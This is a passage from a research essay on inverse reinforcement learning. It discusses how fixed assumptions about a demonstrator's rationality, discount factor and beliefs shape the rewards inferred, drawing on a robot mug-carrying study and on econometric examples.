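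The linear policy is another possible cause. An operator might hold water back until the lake nears the flood level and then release it quickly. A straight line fitted to that rule in wet years would differ from one fitted in dry years, so the inferred preferences could change even if the rule did not. Fixing the noise variance does not cause this problem, because a different value would only multiply the whole Jacobian by a constant.

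The researchers warn that when features are badly designed, one of them tends to get all the weight. The weight of 0.94 on floods comes close to that. The researchers recommend working closely with specialists in the field, but specialists who know about the 1987 flood may readily accept a result that seems to reflect it.

### A separate β for each feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* comes closer to testing expert parameters on people, because the researchers told the participants what to care about. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug across a table. Their four objectives were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from people. The researchers treated equal weights on these objectives as the true reward.

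Each participant taught the robot with three methods. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would currently move, or first named the feature it was unsure about. For each of two features, the participant gave three demonstrations per method, which the researchers combined with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations that neglected that feature. When the robot had named the feature, the learner used a high β for it and a low β for the other features in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the earlier ones. The researchers had tuned both values on simulated people, not on the participants' data.

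The score was the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled so that the difference between the worst and best movements is about 1. The table shows the average change in this score after the new demonstrations.

| How the robot asked | β in the learner | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | Same for all features | −0.018 |
| Showed its current movement | Same for all features | −0.016 |
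| Named the feature | Same for all features | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | Separate for each feature | +0.021 |

The last two rows use the same demonstrations, so the difference between them comes entirely from the assumption about the expert. When all three methods used separate values of β, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence for modelling attention than for the claim that naming a feature produces better demonstrations. The improvement was also small, at about 2% of the scale, and the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

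The participants' behaviour only partly fits the model. As expected, they became less consistent on the features that the robot had not named. But they also differed more from one another on the named feature. When the robot named the distance to people, the standard deviation between participants was 0.099, compared with 0.022 when it only asked for a demonstration. The researchers think some participants tried to keep as far away as possible while others showed a safe working distance. These are different objectives, and changing β cannot account for that difference.

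### What economists fix in advance

Economists who estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices usually state their strongest assumptions as conditions for identification. According to Rawat and Rust, they often treat the discount factor as known and assume that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. Both assumptions are infinitely strong priors on the expert. Rawat and Rust call fixing one action's reward in every state "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can lead to wrong predictions about new policies.

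The discount factor can do the same. Suppose half of homeowners buy insulation when it is offered at a price of 10, and it gives them the same benefit every year from then on. At β = 1, an even split means the total discounted benefit equals the price. An economist who fixes γ at 0.95 infers an annual benefit of 0.53, while one who fixes it at 0.90 infers 1.11. Both estimates fit the data perfectly. But if a new type of insulation costs 3 and lasts five years, the first economist predicts that 32% of homeowners will buy it, and the second predicts 75%.

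Sometimes the situation justifies the fixed value. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' model of people reading serialised fiction, in which a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. That assumption is easier to defend than an arbitrary reward for some action in every state. Economists can also fix the reward and estimate the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and used the players' choice of serve direction to infer how they thought direction affected their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why players serve suboptimally. Reddy and colleagues used the same approach in their simulations.

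Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so an economist who needs only those predictions doesn't have to defend the fixed values. IRL researchers could check whether a prior over expert parameters needs defending by moving the estimate along a direction the data don't identify and seeing whether the prediction they care about changes.

### Where the simulations remain untested

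The human studies support the simulations' finding that a model of the expert's errors should adapt to the person and the task. The evidence comes from Ghosal and colleagues' seven participants, Choi and Kim's taxi drivers and the people teaching the robot, although the heavier-tailed prior on the weights may partly explain the taxi result. Unless researchers assign the reward, they cannot use human studies to check whether underestimating β is safer than overestimating it, or whether a 90% interval contains the true weights 90% of the time. None of these studies varied the strength of a prior on the expert, so they don't show how strong it should be.

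Field experiments offer a harder test than held-out data, because they change the environment. Rawat and Rust cite two cases, one by Todd and Wolpin in 2006 and one by Lee and colleagues in 2026, where a model fitted only to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would behave. The log-policy reward from the motorway example would probably fail such a test. But passing it only rules out the combinations of reward and expert that respond differently to that change. An experiment that lowers a price, for instance, may provide little evidence about what people would do if they learned that their beliefs were wrong.
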